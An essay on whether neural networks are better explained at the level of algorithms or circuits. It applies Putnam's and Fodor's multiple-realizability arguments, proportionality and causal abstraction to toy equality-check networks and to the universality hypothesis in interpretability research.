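# Does Cross-Model Universality Show That Neural Networks Should Be Explained by Their Algorithms?

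## Networks, circuits, algorithms and the question of level

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large table of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the program's answers fit the examples it receives. Many different sets of weights can fit the same examples, so two networks trained on the same task can give the same answers and differ in almost every weight. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, has raised the further possibility that two such networks carry out the same steps with different internal parts.

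Suppose both networks answer 1 to some input and a researcher wants to know why. She can trace the weights and parts that produced the 1, which gives her a separate account for each network, or she can state the steps, which gives her one account that covers both. Which of these explains the answer? In the 1960s and 1970s, the philosophers of mind Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor drew a strong conclusion from a similar fact about minds and brains, and their reasoning seems at first sight to apply to networks too.

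### The parts of a network

A neuron in a network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, also contain attention heads. For each word in a text, an attention head scores the words up to that point for relevance and passes information from the high-scoring ones to the current position.

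A network's architecture is its fixed plan, which sets the number and size of its layers, the kinds of parts they contain and how those parts connect. The seed is the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing only the seed is enough to give a network different final weights.

Interpretability researchers usually describe networks in larger units than single weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), an essay that gave the field much of its vocabulary, defines a feature as a quantity that varies with the input and corresponds to a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons. Sometimes the direction is a single neuron. In InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in the essay, some neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. But a neuron does not always correspond to a single feature, and another neuron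 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In InceptionV1, for example, one neuron detects cars through weights connecting it to earlier features that detect wheels in the lower part of its receptive field and car windows in the upper part. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure described by what each step computes, not by which parts of the network compute it.

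A toy task from Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates the difference. The task has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether x₁ equals x₂ and whether x₃ equals x₄, then returns 1 if the two checks gave the same result. The results of the two checks are algorithmic variables, meaning intermediate quantities in the algorithm.

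Their network for this task has four input units, two layers of four neurons and an output. Two neurons in the first of those layers compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Both neurons give 0 when x₁ and x₂ are equal; otherwise, one gives 1 and the other gives 0. So this pair of neurons holds the result of the first check, with h₁ equal to h₂ exactly when x₁ equals x₂. The other two neurons in the layer do the same for x₃ and x₄, and the rest of the network compares the two results.

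Another network could run this algorithm with the checks in different neurons, or with one check in an earlier layer than the other. A network could also get every answer right with a different algorithm. The correct answer is 1 whenever the number of ones among the four inputs is even, so a network could add up its inputs and test whether the total is even, without ever comparing x₁ with x₂. Two networks that give the same answers may therefore use different algorithms, and even two that use the same algorithm may have different circuits.

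### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr introduced the standard way of sorting such descriptions. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies it to networks. Marr's computational level describes what function a system performs. The algorithmic level, which Marr also called representational, describes how the system represents information and the steps it takes from input to output. The implementation level describes which physical components carry out those steps. A supermarket cash register, for example, performs addition. It might add decimal numerals, starting with the rightmost digits and carrying, or it might add binary ones, and either procedure could run on mechanical parts or on silicon. In the toy task, the table of correct answers belongs to the computational level, the equality checks and the even-number test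 are rival accounts at the algorithmic level, and the neurons h₁ and h₂ belong to the implementation level.

Marr's scheme does not settle which level explains a given answer. He and his colleagues hold that a full understanding needs all three, since each contributes something the others leave out. The levels are also less sharply separated than the cash register suggests. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a common method for training networks. Adam, one version of it, specifies a particular schedule for updating the weights, and a Python program for Adam specifies still more, such as the learning rate. Each is a fair description of what the computer is doing. Two networks might likewise share an algorithm under a coarse description and differ under a finer one, so anyone who appeals to a shared algorithm needs to say how coarse the description may be.

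### Interventions and proportionality

Choosing between levels requires a view of what an explanation is for. Geiger and colleagues adopt the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist view, on which explaining an outcome means identifying what made a difference to it. The explanation should make it possible to work out what would have happened had things been different and, at least in principle, to exert some control over the outcome. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the toy algorithm, one could hold the result of the second check at "equal" whatever x₃ and x₄ are, and see what happens to the answer.

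Many variables, at different levels of detail, pass this test, and a further requirement is supposed to narrow them down. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, who was concerned with how mental states can cause anything if brain states already do, illustrated this requirement in 1992 with a pigeon named Sophie. Her trainer has taught her to peck only at red things. When someone shows her a scarlet triangle, she pecks. Did she peck because the triangle was scarlet, or because it was red?

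Yablo's answer is that Sophie pecked because the triangle was red. He requires causes to be proportional to their effects, meaning that a cause should be described with neither more nor less detail than makes a difference to the effect. In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, he puts this as a demand that "nothing less would have done" and "nothing more was needed". "Coloured" is not specific enough, because Sophie would have ignored a blue triangle. To test for excess detail, Yablo asks whether the effect would still have occurred if the less specific cause had been present without the more specific one. "Scarlet" is too specific by this test, because Sophie would also have pecked at a triangle of another red, such as crimson.

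Philosophers disagree about whether violating the requirement makes a causal claim false. Yablo holds that "the scarlet caused the peck" is false. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected to requirements of this kind with an arithmetical example. Suppose that one quantity determines another, and that the values 3 and 22 both yield 6. The 3 was not needed for the 6, because 22 would also have produced it, yet it seems wrong to deny that the 3 caused the 6 when 3 was the value that occurred. Woodward accepts the objection. In *Proportionality* (2021), a Brains Blog post on the argument of his book *Causation with a Human Face*, he rejects as false the claim that Sophie pecked because the triangle was coloured, since it implies that she would peck at blue. He treats the claim about scarlet as true but incomplete, because it omits that other reds would have worked too. Causal claims can omit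 more or less, so on this account proportionality is a matter of degree and a reason to prefer one true claim to another.

If Yablo is right, an explanation of a network that cites needless detail about its circuit may be false, whereas if Woodward is right, it can be true but worse than an explanation that cites the algorithm.

To apply the requirement to the toy network, suppose the inputs begin with 1 and 0, so that h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Had they begun with 0 and 1, the activations would have swapped and the answer would have been the same. The exact activations are a more specific version of the fact that the first pair is unequal, roughly as scarlet is a more specific version of red. This comparison needs only one network. A second network with a different circuit adds variation, because the result of the check can now be in entirely different parts. How much this adds to the case for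 the algorithm depends on which alternatives are considered. The philosopher Touborg describes a proportional cause as one at "just the right level of detail" and argues that anyone who makes proportionality a condition on causation should treat it as relative to a domain of events.

### Causal abstraction

The claim that the equality checks are "the algorithm of this network" could be false, and causal abstraction gives interpretability researchers a way to test it. Informally, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues propose this relation as an account of what it is for a system to implement a computation. The match must hold for hypothetical changes to the algorithm's variables and the corresponding parts of the network, as well as for what actually happens.

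The usual test is the interchange intervention, which replaces the activation of some part of the network with the one it has on another input. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is 0. Suppose we record h₁ and h₂ while the network runs on 1, 0, 0, 1, then put those two values into the original run. The matching change in the algorithm sets the first check to "unequal", so the two checks agree and the answer becomes 1. The network's answer also changes to 1. Comparing answers on ordinary inputs could not show where in the network the result of the first check is, or whether the network has such a result at all.

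One algorithm can stand in this relation to many networks, each with its own assignment of parts to variables. This gives a fairly exact meaning to the idea that two networks run the same algorithm on different circuits. Philosophers would call this multiple realization, in which different lower-level structures give different systems the same higher-level property. Those structures, here the circuits, are the property's realizers.

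### Universality

Whether separately trained networks resemble one another inside is an empirical question. Olah and colleagues hypothesized that "[a]nalogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," which they called universality. It was the last of three deliberately speculative claims, and they described their own evidence for it as anecdotal. If universality held in its strongest sense, they argued, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for them in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

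Later work divided the universality hypothesis into a strong and a weak form. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied small networks trained on a family of mathematical tasks. They define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, and weak universality as the claim that models share common principles but implement them through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They took their results to support only the weak form. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) state the two as separate hypotheses and list the random seed and the architecture among the factors that can make circuits vary under the weak one.

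The argument for explaining networks at the algorithm level works only if they share algorithms but differ in their circuits, which is roughly what weak universality describes. Strong universality does not help the argument, because if every network learned the same circuit, a description of that circuit would apply to as many networks as a description of the algorithm.

The argument from universality also requires that networks share an algorithm, not just features. Two networks can have the same feature and use it differently. A curve detector, for example, might feed a circle detector in one image classifier and play some other part in another. Networks can also share an algorithm while the features that fill its steps differ, as two cash registers can carry digits in the same way on different hardware. Even showing that two networks share a feature takes some care. Olah and colleagues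 warn that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies could have highly correlated activations and still be different features. Research on universality often concerns features, and such findings bear only indirectly on the question of level.

Philosophers of mind have already debated much of this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes the worry that a mental state contributes nothing to causing behaviour if its physical realizer already produces that behaviour, and notes that this worry extends to any multiply realizable property. An algorithm that runs on different circuits is such a property. Some philosophers reply that the higher-level property is causally relevant in its own right, others hold that only the realizers really cause the behaviour, and others say that the two levels account for different aspects of it.

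There are three corresponding views about networks. On the algorithm view, the shared procedure explains a network's answers, and the details of the circuit mostly add little, just as it adds little to say that a red object is scarlet. On the circuit view, the explanation lies in the parts and connections that actually produced the answers, whatever other networks do. On the explanandum view, named after the philosophical term for the thing to be explained, the right level depends on what one is asking about.

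## The case for the algorithm level

### Putnam and Fodor on minds

The argument for the algorithm level comes from a dispute about pain. In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, much as water is identical to H₂O. Putnam objected in 1967 that many different creatures seem to feel pain, including humans, other mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts. If pain were one kind of brain state, all these animals would have to be in that state whenever they were in pain, and at no other time. So would any robot or Martian capable of pain, because the theory's defenders thought the identities held by natural law. Putnam judged this very probably false, and since the theory covered every kind of mental state, one exception would refute it.

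The argument's premises are that each mental kind can be realized by different physical kinds, and that a kind with many realizers cannot be identical to any one of them. The conclusion is that no mental kind is identical to a physical kind. This is a claim about identity, so one could accept it and still think that a person's neurons explain why she winces. The corresponding claim about networks is hardly controversial, since nobody thinks that comparing two inputs is the same thing as having a particular pair of neurons.

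Fodor brought explanation into the debate in a 1974 paper on the "special sciences", the sciences other than basic physics, such as psychology and economics. He relied on the distinction between types and tokens, which are individual occurrences of a type. The string "1 1 2" contains three tokens of two types of numeral. Fodor accepted that every token psychological event is a physical event, but denied that each psychological type corresponds to a physical type.

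He drew a diagram to show why this matters. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, redraws it as one law of a higher-level science above a row of laws from a lower-level science:

Higher level: if P, then Q.
Lower level: if A₁, then B₁; if A₂, then B₂; and so on to Aₙ and Bₙ.

Each A is a way of having P, and each B is a way of having Q. On the account of reduction Fodor was working with, reducing the upper law means deriving it from the lower ones, using "bridge laws" to connect the two vocabularies. But P has no single counterpart at the lower level, so its bridge law has to link it to "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ". Fodor thought it overwhelmingly likely that this disjunction would not be a kind in any physical science and would not appear in its laws. The upper law would then describe a regularity that no law of the lower science describes.

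The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example of such a regularity in 1984. A pedestrian sees a car accident, runs to a phone booth and dials 9, then 1. He will almost certainly dial another 1 next. An account of his neurons and muscles connects one way of having learned the emergency number, one way of noticing an emergency and one sequence of finger movements. Another pedestrian would need a different account, and we can find the generalization that covers both only by describing what they know and intend.

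Putnam's best-known example of a superior higher-level explanation, from 1975, concerns a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on a side. A rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on a side, goes through the square hole because its sides are shorter than the hole's, but not through the round one because its diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is too long. One could in principle derive whether the peg fits by describing every molecule of the peg and board, but the sizes and shapes would be lost among facts that could have been different without affecting the result. Haug's *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* quotes Putnam as wanting an explanation that is correct "whether the peg consists of molecules, or continuous rigid substance, or whatever". Putnam did not mind whether one called the molecular account a terrible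 explanation or no explanation at all, but he insisted that it was objectively inferior, because a more general explanation serves the scientific aim of finding laws.

### The same argument about networks

Applied to neural networks, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Two networks run the same algorithm.
2. They run it on different circuits.
3. Exchanging one circuit for another that runs the same algorithm leaves the answers as they were, whereas changing the values of the algorithm's variables changes them.
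4. An explanation of an answer should include what makes a difference to it and leave out what does not.

So the algorithm explains the answers, and the details of the circuit do not belong in the explanation.

Premises 1 and 2 are the empirical premises, and weak universality would establish them. Premise 4 is a version of proportionality. The argument depends most on premise 3, which concerns interventions on the algorithm's variables. Premise 3 does not imply that replacing the whole algorithm would change the answers, since another algorithm might compute the same function.

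The analogy with minds is close but imperfect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that arguments for multiple realizability have leaned heavily on computer software, which can run on many kinds of hardware. We know what machines running the same software have in common because a programmer wrote the program. Nobody writes down the algorithm of a trained network, so Premise 1 is a hypothesis that researchers have to test in each network.

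### One algorithm in two networks

The four-input equality task is small enough to check all this by hand. XNOR is the operation that returns 1 when its two inputs are the same and 0 otherwise. The algorithm is then

b₁ = XNOR(x₁, x₂), b₂ = XNOR(x₃, x₄), answer = XNOR(b₁, b₂).

The network that Geiger and colleagues designed for it starts by subtracting the members of each pair in both directions, in h₁ and h₂ for the first pair and in h₃ and h₄ for the second. Write p for h₁ + h₂, which is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, and write q for h₃ + h₄. The second layer holds ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output is

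y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q),

and we read y = 0 as the answer 1 and a positive y as the answer 0. When both pairs match, y is 0. When neither matches, the sum inside the ReLU is −1.98, so y is again 0. When only one matches, y is 0.01. The minus signs are essential. With +0.99 in those two places, y would be 1.98 when neither pair matches, and the network would answer 1 only if both pairs matched.

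To say that this network implements the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues require a translation between the two. Call the network L and the algorithm H. A map τ turns the values of the network's units into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers, the maps must satisfy

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

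Here L_i is the network after intervention i, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. Under this equation, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. In the simplest case, called constructive abstraction, each algorithmic variable corresponds to its own group of units. In the subtracting network, b₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂, and is 1 when h₁ equals h₂. In the same way, b₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄. The second layer doesn't correspond to any algorithmic variable.

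*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proves that every translation of this kind breaks down into three operations, which together specify the detail the algorithm leaves out. The first drops variables, here the second layer. The second merges variables, as when h₁ and h₂ become one quantity. The third merges values, so that the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "unequal". The paper compares this third operation to Yablo's pigeon, which responds the same way to every shade of red.

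Now take a second network, which starts by adding. Its first layer contains

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and g₂ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂),

with g₃ and g₄ defined in the same way for x₃ and x₄. On inputs of 0 and 1, g₁ is 1 when both members of the pair are 1, and g₂ is 1 when both are 0. The sum g₁ + g₂ is therefore b₁ itself, and g₃ + g₄ is b₂. Two units in the next layer compute the difference between these sums in each direction, and y is their total, so that y is 0 when the sums are equal and 1 when they are not. We read y as before.

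| x₁, x₂ | b₁ | Subtracting network: h₁, h₂ | Adding network: g₁, g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The two codes are nearly opposite. Inactivity in the first pair of units means "equal" in the subtracting network and "unequal" in the adding network.

Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair differs, the second matches, and both networks answer 0. To set b₁ to 1 in the subtracting network, we overwrite (1, 0) with (0, 0), and y falls from 0.01 to 0. In the adding network, we overwrite (0, 0) with (0, 1) or (1, 0), and y falls from 1 to 0. Both answers become 1, matching the algorithm's output under the same intervention. The match holds for every binary input and for interventions on either variable, because each network's output depends on the first layer only through two sums that carry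 the values of b₁ and b₂.

An intervention described by its effect on units does not carry over from one network to the other. Both networks answer 1 on the input 1, 1, 1, 1. Setting the first two hidden units to zero changes nothing in the subtracting network, where they were already zero, but it changes the adding network's answer to 0. A single rule for what an intervention will do in both networks has to be stated in terms of b₁.

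At a finer grain, though, the two networks run different algorithms. One detects unequal pairs by finding that one member is larger, while the other detects equal pairs by finding two ones or two zeros. Premise 1 is therefore true of these networks if we treat the equality check as a single step, but false if we consider how each network does the check.

### What the third premise requires

To judge whether a circuit's details are irrelevant to a network's answers, we can use a test from Woodward (2018), *Explanatory autonomy*, which he calls conditional irrelevance. Lower-level variables are irrelevant to an effect, conditional on some higher-level variables, if three conditions hold. First, interventions on the higher-level variables change the effect. Second, interventions on the lower-level variables can change it too. Third, once we fix the higher-level values, no further intervention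 on the lower-level variables that is consistent with those values changes the effect. A gas comes close to meeting this test. Given its temperature and other thermodynamic variables, the positions and momenta of its molecules make almost no further difference to its large-scale behaviour.

Woodward stresses that conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realizability, which requires only that some different lower-level states give the same higher-level state. Conditional irrelevance requires that none of the lower-level variation consistent with the higher-level state make a difference to what is being explained. So premises 1 and 2 do not establish premise 3. Two networks with the same algorithm and different circuits are only two of the possible cases, and the answers might still depend on the circuit in others.

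Within the subtracting network, the test succeeds at first. If we hold b₁ at "unequal" and swap the state (1, 0) for (0, 1), y stays the same. The weights also pass, since on binary inputs the two weights of −0.99 could take any common value above −1 and up to 0 without changing any answer. At +0.99 the answers change, but then the network no longer computes XNOR of b₁ and b₂.

The test fails if we allow states that the network never reaches. Suppose we force h₁ and h₂ both to 1 on the input 0, 0, 0, 0. No input can produce that state, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. The two units are equal, so the rule for reading b₁ gives "equal" and the algorithm's answer is 1, but the network's y is 0.02, which means 0. Geiger and colleagues avoid this by letting τ be partial, that is, undefined on some states, and by tying constructive abstraction to values the network takes on its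 inputs.

Which details of a circuit explain a network's success also depends on the range of inputs. If the inputs can be 2 as well as 0 and 1, the network might be given 2, 0, 1, 0. Neither pair matches, so the right answer is 1, and the subtracting network gives it. Changing its two weights from −0.99 to 0 made no difference when the inputs were only 0 and 1, but here it makes y equal to 1 and the answer wrong.

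Whether the circuit is relevant also depends on the effect we want to explain. It is relevant to the raw output y, because an input with one matching pair gives 0.01 in the subtracting network and 1 in the adding network. The choice of circuit stops mattering only when we read y as an answer of 0 or 1.

Even fully passing the test would not establish Putnam's conclusion. Woodward concludes that the higher-level explanation is no worse than the lower-level one, even if we could produce the lower-level one. The philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies, who use a similar condition, hold that a true higher-level causal claim can exclude a lower-level one, but Woodward does not.

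His main reason for using higher-level explanations is that they are often the only ones we can write out. Richard Feynman remarked in the mid-1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved. A researcher who has every weight of a large language model is in a similar position. Unlike Feynman, she can run the model under any intervention and see what happens, but she learns the answers one case at a time, without a pattern that would let her predict them. This reason to prefer the algorithm is weak for the subtracting network, because it has only 36 weights, a third of them zero, and a few lines of arithmetic show how its answers depend on the weights.

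### Generality and relevance

Putnam's case for the peg contains two arguments, and they put different demands on the evidence from networks.

According to the generality argument, the higher-level explanation is better because it covers more cases. The XNOR explanation covers both of our networks, while an explanation that cites h₁ and h₂ covers only one. Fodor's disjunction here is that the first pair is equal if and only if h₁ and h₂ are both 0, or exactly one of g₁ and g₂ is 1, or some further condition holds in some further network. The description of the units doesn't show why these conditions belong together. Reductionists have answers. Sober points out that there may also be lower-level laws worth finding, and Jaegwon Kim argued that a reduction can proceed one kind of structure at a time.

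Anyone making this argument must also specify whether possible networks count or only trained ones. Putnam counted possible cases, since his peg could have been made of a continuous substance, though no real peg is. If possible networks count, the adding network supports the argument even though nobody has trained it, and studies of whether trained networks converge are irrelevant. If only trained networks count, those studies are essential, but then the explanation of one network's answer gets better whenever somebody trains another network that runs the same algorithm, which is hard to believe.

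Preferring more general explanations also gives us no reason to stop at the algorithm. A table of the correct answers covers every network that solves the task, whatever its algorithm, so by this standard it should be a better explanation than the algorithm. We can rule out the table by requiring an explanation to predict the effects of interventions inside the network. The table has no variable corresponding to b₁, so we can't use it to predict what happens when we change b₁ and leave the inputs alone. But that requirement comes from the interventionist view of explanation, not from a preference for generality.

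According to the relevance argument, the higher-level explanation is better because it leaves out what does not matter, however many cases it covers. Putnam seems to have held this view. In a footnote that Sober quotes, Putnam supposes that only the usual protoplasm and DNA could realize human psychology. He says that identifying psychological states with their physical realizations would still be wrong, because it would have "no explanatory value in psychology". Sober calls the remark curious and sets it aside, since most philosophers have not understood the argument this way. He also finds it unclear how to spell out the notion of relevance that the argument needs.

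Haug tries to separate abstraction from generality. Suppose a singer breaks a wine glass by singing the word "shatter" loud and high. An explanation that cites pitch and intensity is better than one that adds the word's meaning, but not because it covers more glasses. Haug then looks for cases where one description is more abstract than another without being more general. Everything that has a hue has a colour and vice versa, but "having a hue" leaves out saturation and brightness. Haug thinks such properties differ in the number of dimensions along which they can vary. The peg's squareness varies only in side length, and its rigidity only in stiffness, while its microscopic structure varies in its components, the bonds between them and the angles of those bonds, among other things. The macroscopic explanation omits these dimensions, and would do so even if only one microscopic structure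 could make a rigid peg.

This also gives him a reply to the disjunction. Suppose somebody joins every possible microscopic realizer of a 15/16-inch peg with "or". The disjunctive property applies to exactly the same objects as the macroscopic one, so neither is more general. But the disjunction still brings in all the microscopic dimensions, which the macroscopic property leaves out.

Applied to networks, the relevance argument would make a single case sufficient. The algorithm leaves out the subtracting network's 36 weights, and on Haug's account that counts in its favour whether or not another network exists. But a dimension the algorithm lacks may still be relevant. Haug considers the objection that one needs variation in the realizers to show that they make no difference. He answers that one can discover and confirm the rule about pegs and holes without knowing what pegs are made of.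 That seems right about confirming the rule, but it does not show that the omitted details make no difference, which is a claim about what would happen if they varied. For example, the weights of −0.99 seemed to make no difference until we allowed inputs of 2.

One can vary the details inside a single network, as the swap of (1, 0) for (0, 1) did. Strictly speaking, this is still multiple realization. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes realization by different kinds of structure from a more radical sort, in which one system realizes the same state differently at different times. The two ways of coding "unequal" are a small example of the more radical sort. The relevance argument therefore doesn't need a second network, but its best evidence still comes from different lower-level states that have the same higher-level description.

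### The argument in current interpretability research

Geiger and colleagues cite Putnam, Fodor and Marr for the claim that unlimited access to every neuron in a brain would still leave us far from understanding thought. They add that researchers have nearly that much access to artificial networks, which makes these networks a good place to test the claim. They argue for explaining networks by their algorithms because algorithms help us predict behavior. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, and we explain this by the XNOR algorithm. If we then replace the faces with arrows, we expect her to succeed again, because she only has to apply the same comparison to new items.

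The case for the algorithm level still requires attention to the implementation. An algorithm predicts behaviour on new inputs only if the system takes those inputs into the same procedure, and that depends on how it runs the procedure. The two toy networks agree on every binary input and on every intervention that swaps in values from binary inputs, but they differ on the input 2, 2, 1, 1. Both pairs match, and the subtracting network answers 1. In the adding network, g₁ + g₂ is 3 and g₃ + g₄ is 1, so it answers 0. Someone who knew only that both "run the XNOR algorithm" would have predicted the same answer from both.

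Training can also produce networks that run this algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports that networks trained on a version of the task represent whether each pair matches, and that this representation cannot be split into representations of the individual items. The researchers had to rotate the space of activations to find the variables, because each one corresponded to a set of directions across many neurons rather than to its own group of neurons, as in the hand-built examples. Geiger and colleagues allow for such distributed variables in their condition by permitting a change of coordinates before the grouping. They present the condition as necessary for implementing an algorithm and leave open whether some changes of coordinates are too contrived to count. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations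 Across Neural Networks* (2026) also treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation and asks for further theory to complement it.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that knowing a network approximates a particular symbolic system helps to explain why the network behaves as it does, even if the steps it takes involve no symbols. This is a defence of Marr's computational level, one level above the algorithm, and it would hold even if the network's algorithm turned out to be nothing like the symbolic one. It gives the algorithm view only partial support, because it shares the preference for abstraction but does not require an account of the algorithm.

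The current argument closest to Putnam's is in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares interpretability with the history of neuroscience. The paper advises researchers to treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis, and to look for what stays the same when conditions or implementations change. If the components vary from seed to seed but the organization of their roles does not, the explanation may belong at the level of the organization. The paper cites studies in which algorithms stayed relatively consistent across training, task and model size while the components running them changed. It also discusses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. Separately trained autoencoders can find different individual features and still pick out the same subspace, that is, the same set of directions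 taken together.

Hu and colleagues make a weaker claim for invariance than Putnam made for generality. They allow that the search for invariance might confirm the level a researcher started with, lead her to a more abstract one, or show that several levels capture different parts of the mechanism. They also want her to say precisely what she is trying to explain before she starts, which keeps the search from ending at the most abstract level, the table of correct answers. On their approach, a shared algorithm is evidence about where the explanation lies, and finding shared structure lower down, in the circuit, would count just as much.

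## The case for the circuit level

On the circuit view, explaining what a network did means describing the parts that produced its output and how they worked together. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a behaviour down into smaller functions, find the part of the system that performs each one, and check the result by manipulating the parts. Philosophers of science call the resulting account a mechanistic explanation.

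Their example is CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as a phone. Highlighting the label as the region that mattered would not explain why CLIP relied on it rather than on the apple. Researchers looked inside the model and found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and others like it easy to predict. This explanation involves no other network. We would expect another image model with such neurons to make the same mistake, but CLIP made it because of the neurons in CLIP.

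This explanation leaves out nearly all of CLIP's weights, so the circuit view doesn't require every detail, only that an explanation cite the parts that produced the behavior.

### Explaining too much

Putnam held that a molecular account of why the peg fits the square hole is a terrible explanation, or none. Sober replies that "there is a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all." He compares the account with the suggestion that the peg fits because it is green, which is mistaken because the colour has no causal bearing on the fit. The molecular account contains no such mistake, though it may give more detail than we wanted.

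The two cases are easy to confuse because both pass the same test for irrelevance. If the dimensions of the peg and board had stayed the same, the peg would still have fitted had its molecules been different, or had it not been green. Sober reverses the test and asks whether the peg would still have fitted if its dimensions had been different and its molecules exactly the same. That question has no useful answer because nothing could meet that description, so the test cannot show that the dimensions have a causal role and the molecules have none.

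We can try this on the subtracting network. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1 it answers 0, and h₁ is the only active unit in its first layer. Suppose we add a fifth neuron to that layer, with an activation of 0.7 and outgoing weights of zero. Setting h₁ to 0 changes the answer to 1, but changing the fifth neuron's activation has no effect on the answer. An explanation that cites the fifth neuron is therefore like the one that cites the peg's colour. If we ask only whether the answer would have been the same without each detail, h₁ and the fifth neuron look equally dispensable, because the network would have given the same answer with the fifth neuron at 0.2 or with the adding circuit.

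Setting h₁ to 0 changes the answer only because it changes b₁, the result of the first check, as a defender of the algorithm will point out. This is a reason to mention b₁ in the explanation, but h₁ still differs from the fifth neuron because this network stores b₁ in h₁.

Training the adding network has no effect on the old network. The account of this output still identifies the same causes, and we can still use it to work out what would happen if we changed h₁. It loses only the claim to cover every network that runs the algorithm. That loss makes it a worse explanation of this output only if we already assume that generality makes an explanation of a single output better.

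### Breadth and depth

Sober thinks generality, which gives an explanation breadth, is only one of several virtues an explanation can have. Detail gives it depth, and he finds no objective rule for ranking the two, saying that "science has room for both lumpers and splitters." The philosopher Lauren Ross disputes that the choice is only a matter of taste, on grounds that belong to the explanandum view.

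Sober thinks we can have good reasons, and not just tastes, for believing one theory over another. If two theories fit the evidence about equally well, the more unified one will often predict new cases more accurately, which is a reason to accept it. But Putnam and the reductionist start by assuming that both of their explanations are true, so this reason does not settle their dispute. Similarly, while it is still in doubt whether two networks run the same algorithm, the hypothesis that they do may gain support by unifying what we know about them. Once we accept the hypothesis, its unifying power does not make it a better explanation of what either network did.

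His example of depth is smoking. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂, and that different cigarettes contain different ones. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of lung cancer given each ingredient, and let w be the proportion of smokers who inhale A₁. The probability of cancer given smoking is then an average:

p = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂.

If p₁ and p₂ differ, p need not be the correct risk for any patient. We can estimate a patient's risk better if we know which ingredient she inhaled. The two ingredients might also tend to cause different tumours, which respond to different treatments. Putnam's argument implies that "she fell ill because she inhaled A₁" is a terrible explanation, or not an explanation at all, simply because other smokers inhaled A₂. Sober thinks it is good for cancer research that oncologists have not been persuaded by this argument.

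Networks that run the same algorithm can differ in the same way. Suppose that, to save memory, we round each network's output y to one decimal place before reading it. There are 16 binary inputs, and exactly one pair matches in eight of them. On those eight the subtracting network's y is 0.01, which rounds to 0, so we read the wrong answer. The adding network's y is always exactly 0 or 1, so rounding does no harm. If half the networks that run the equality algorithm are of each kind, the chance that one of them answers correctly after rounding is

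½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾,

although no network is right three-quarters of the time. If we know the circuit, we know which figure applies. We also know how to repair the subtracting network, by scaling up its output before rounding.

Even if a subtracting network with a rounded output has stopped running the algorithm, because its final answer no longer matches, the algorithm view lets us say only that it stopped. We need the circuits to explain why it stopped and the other network did not.

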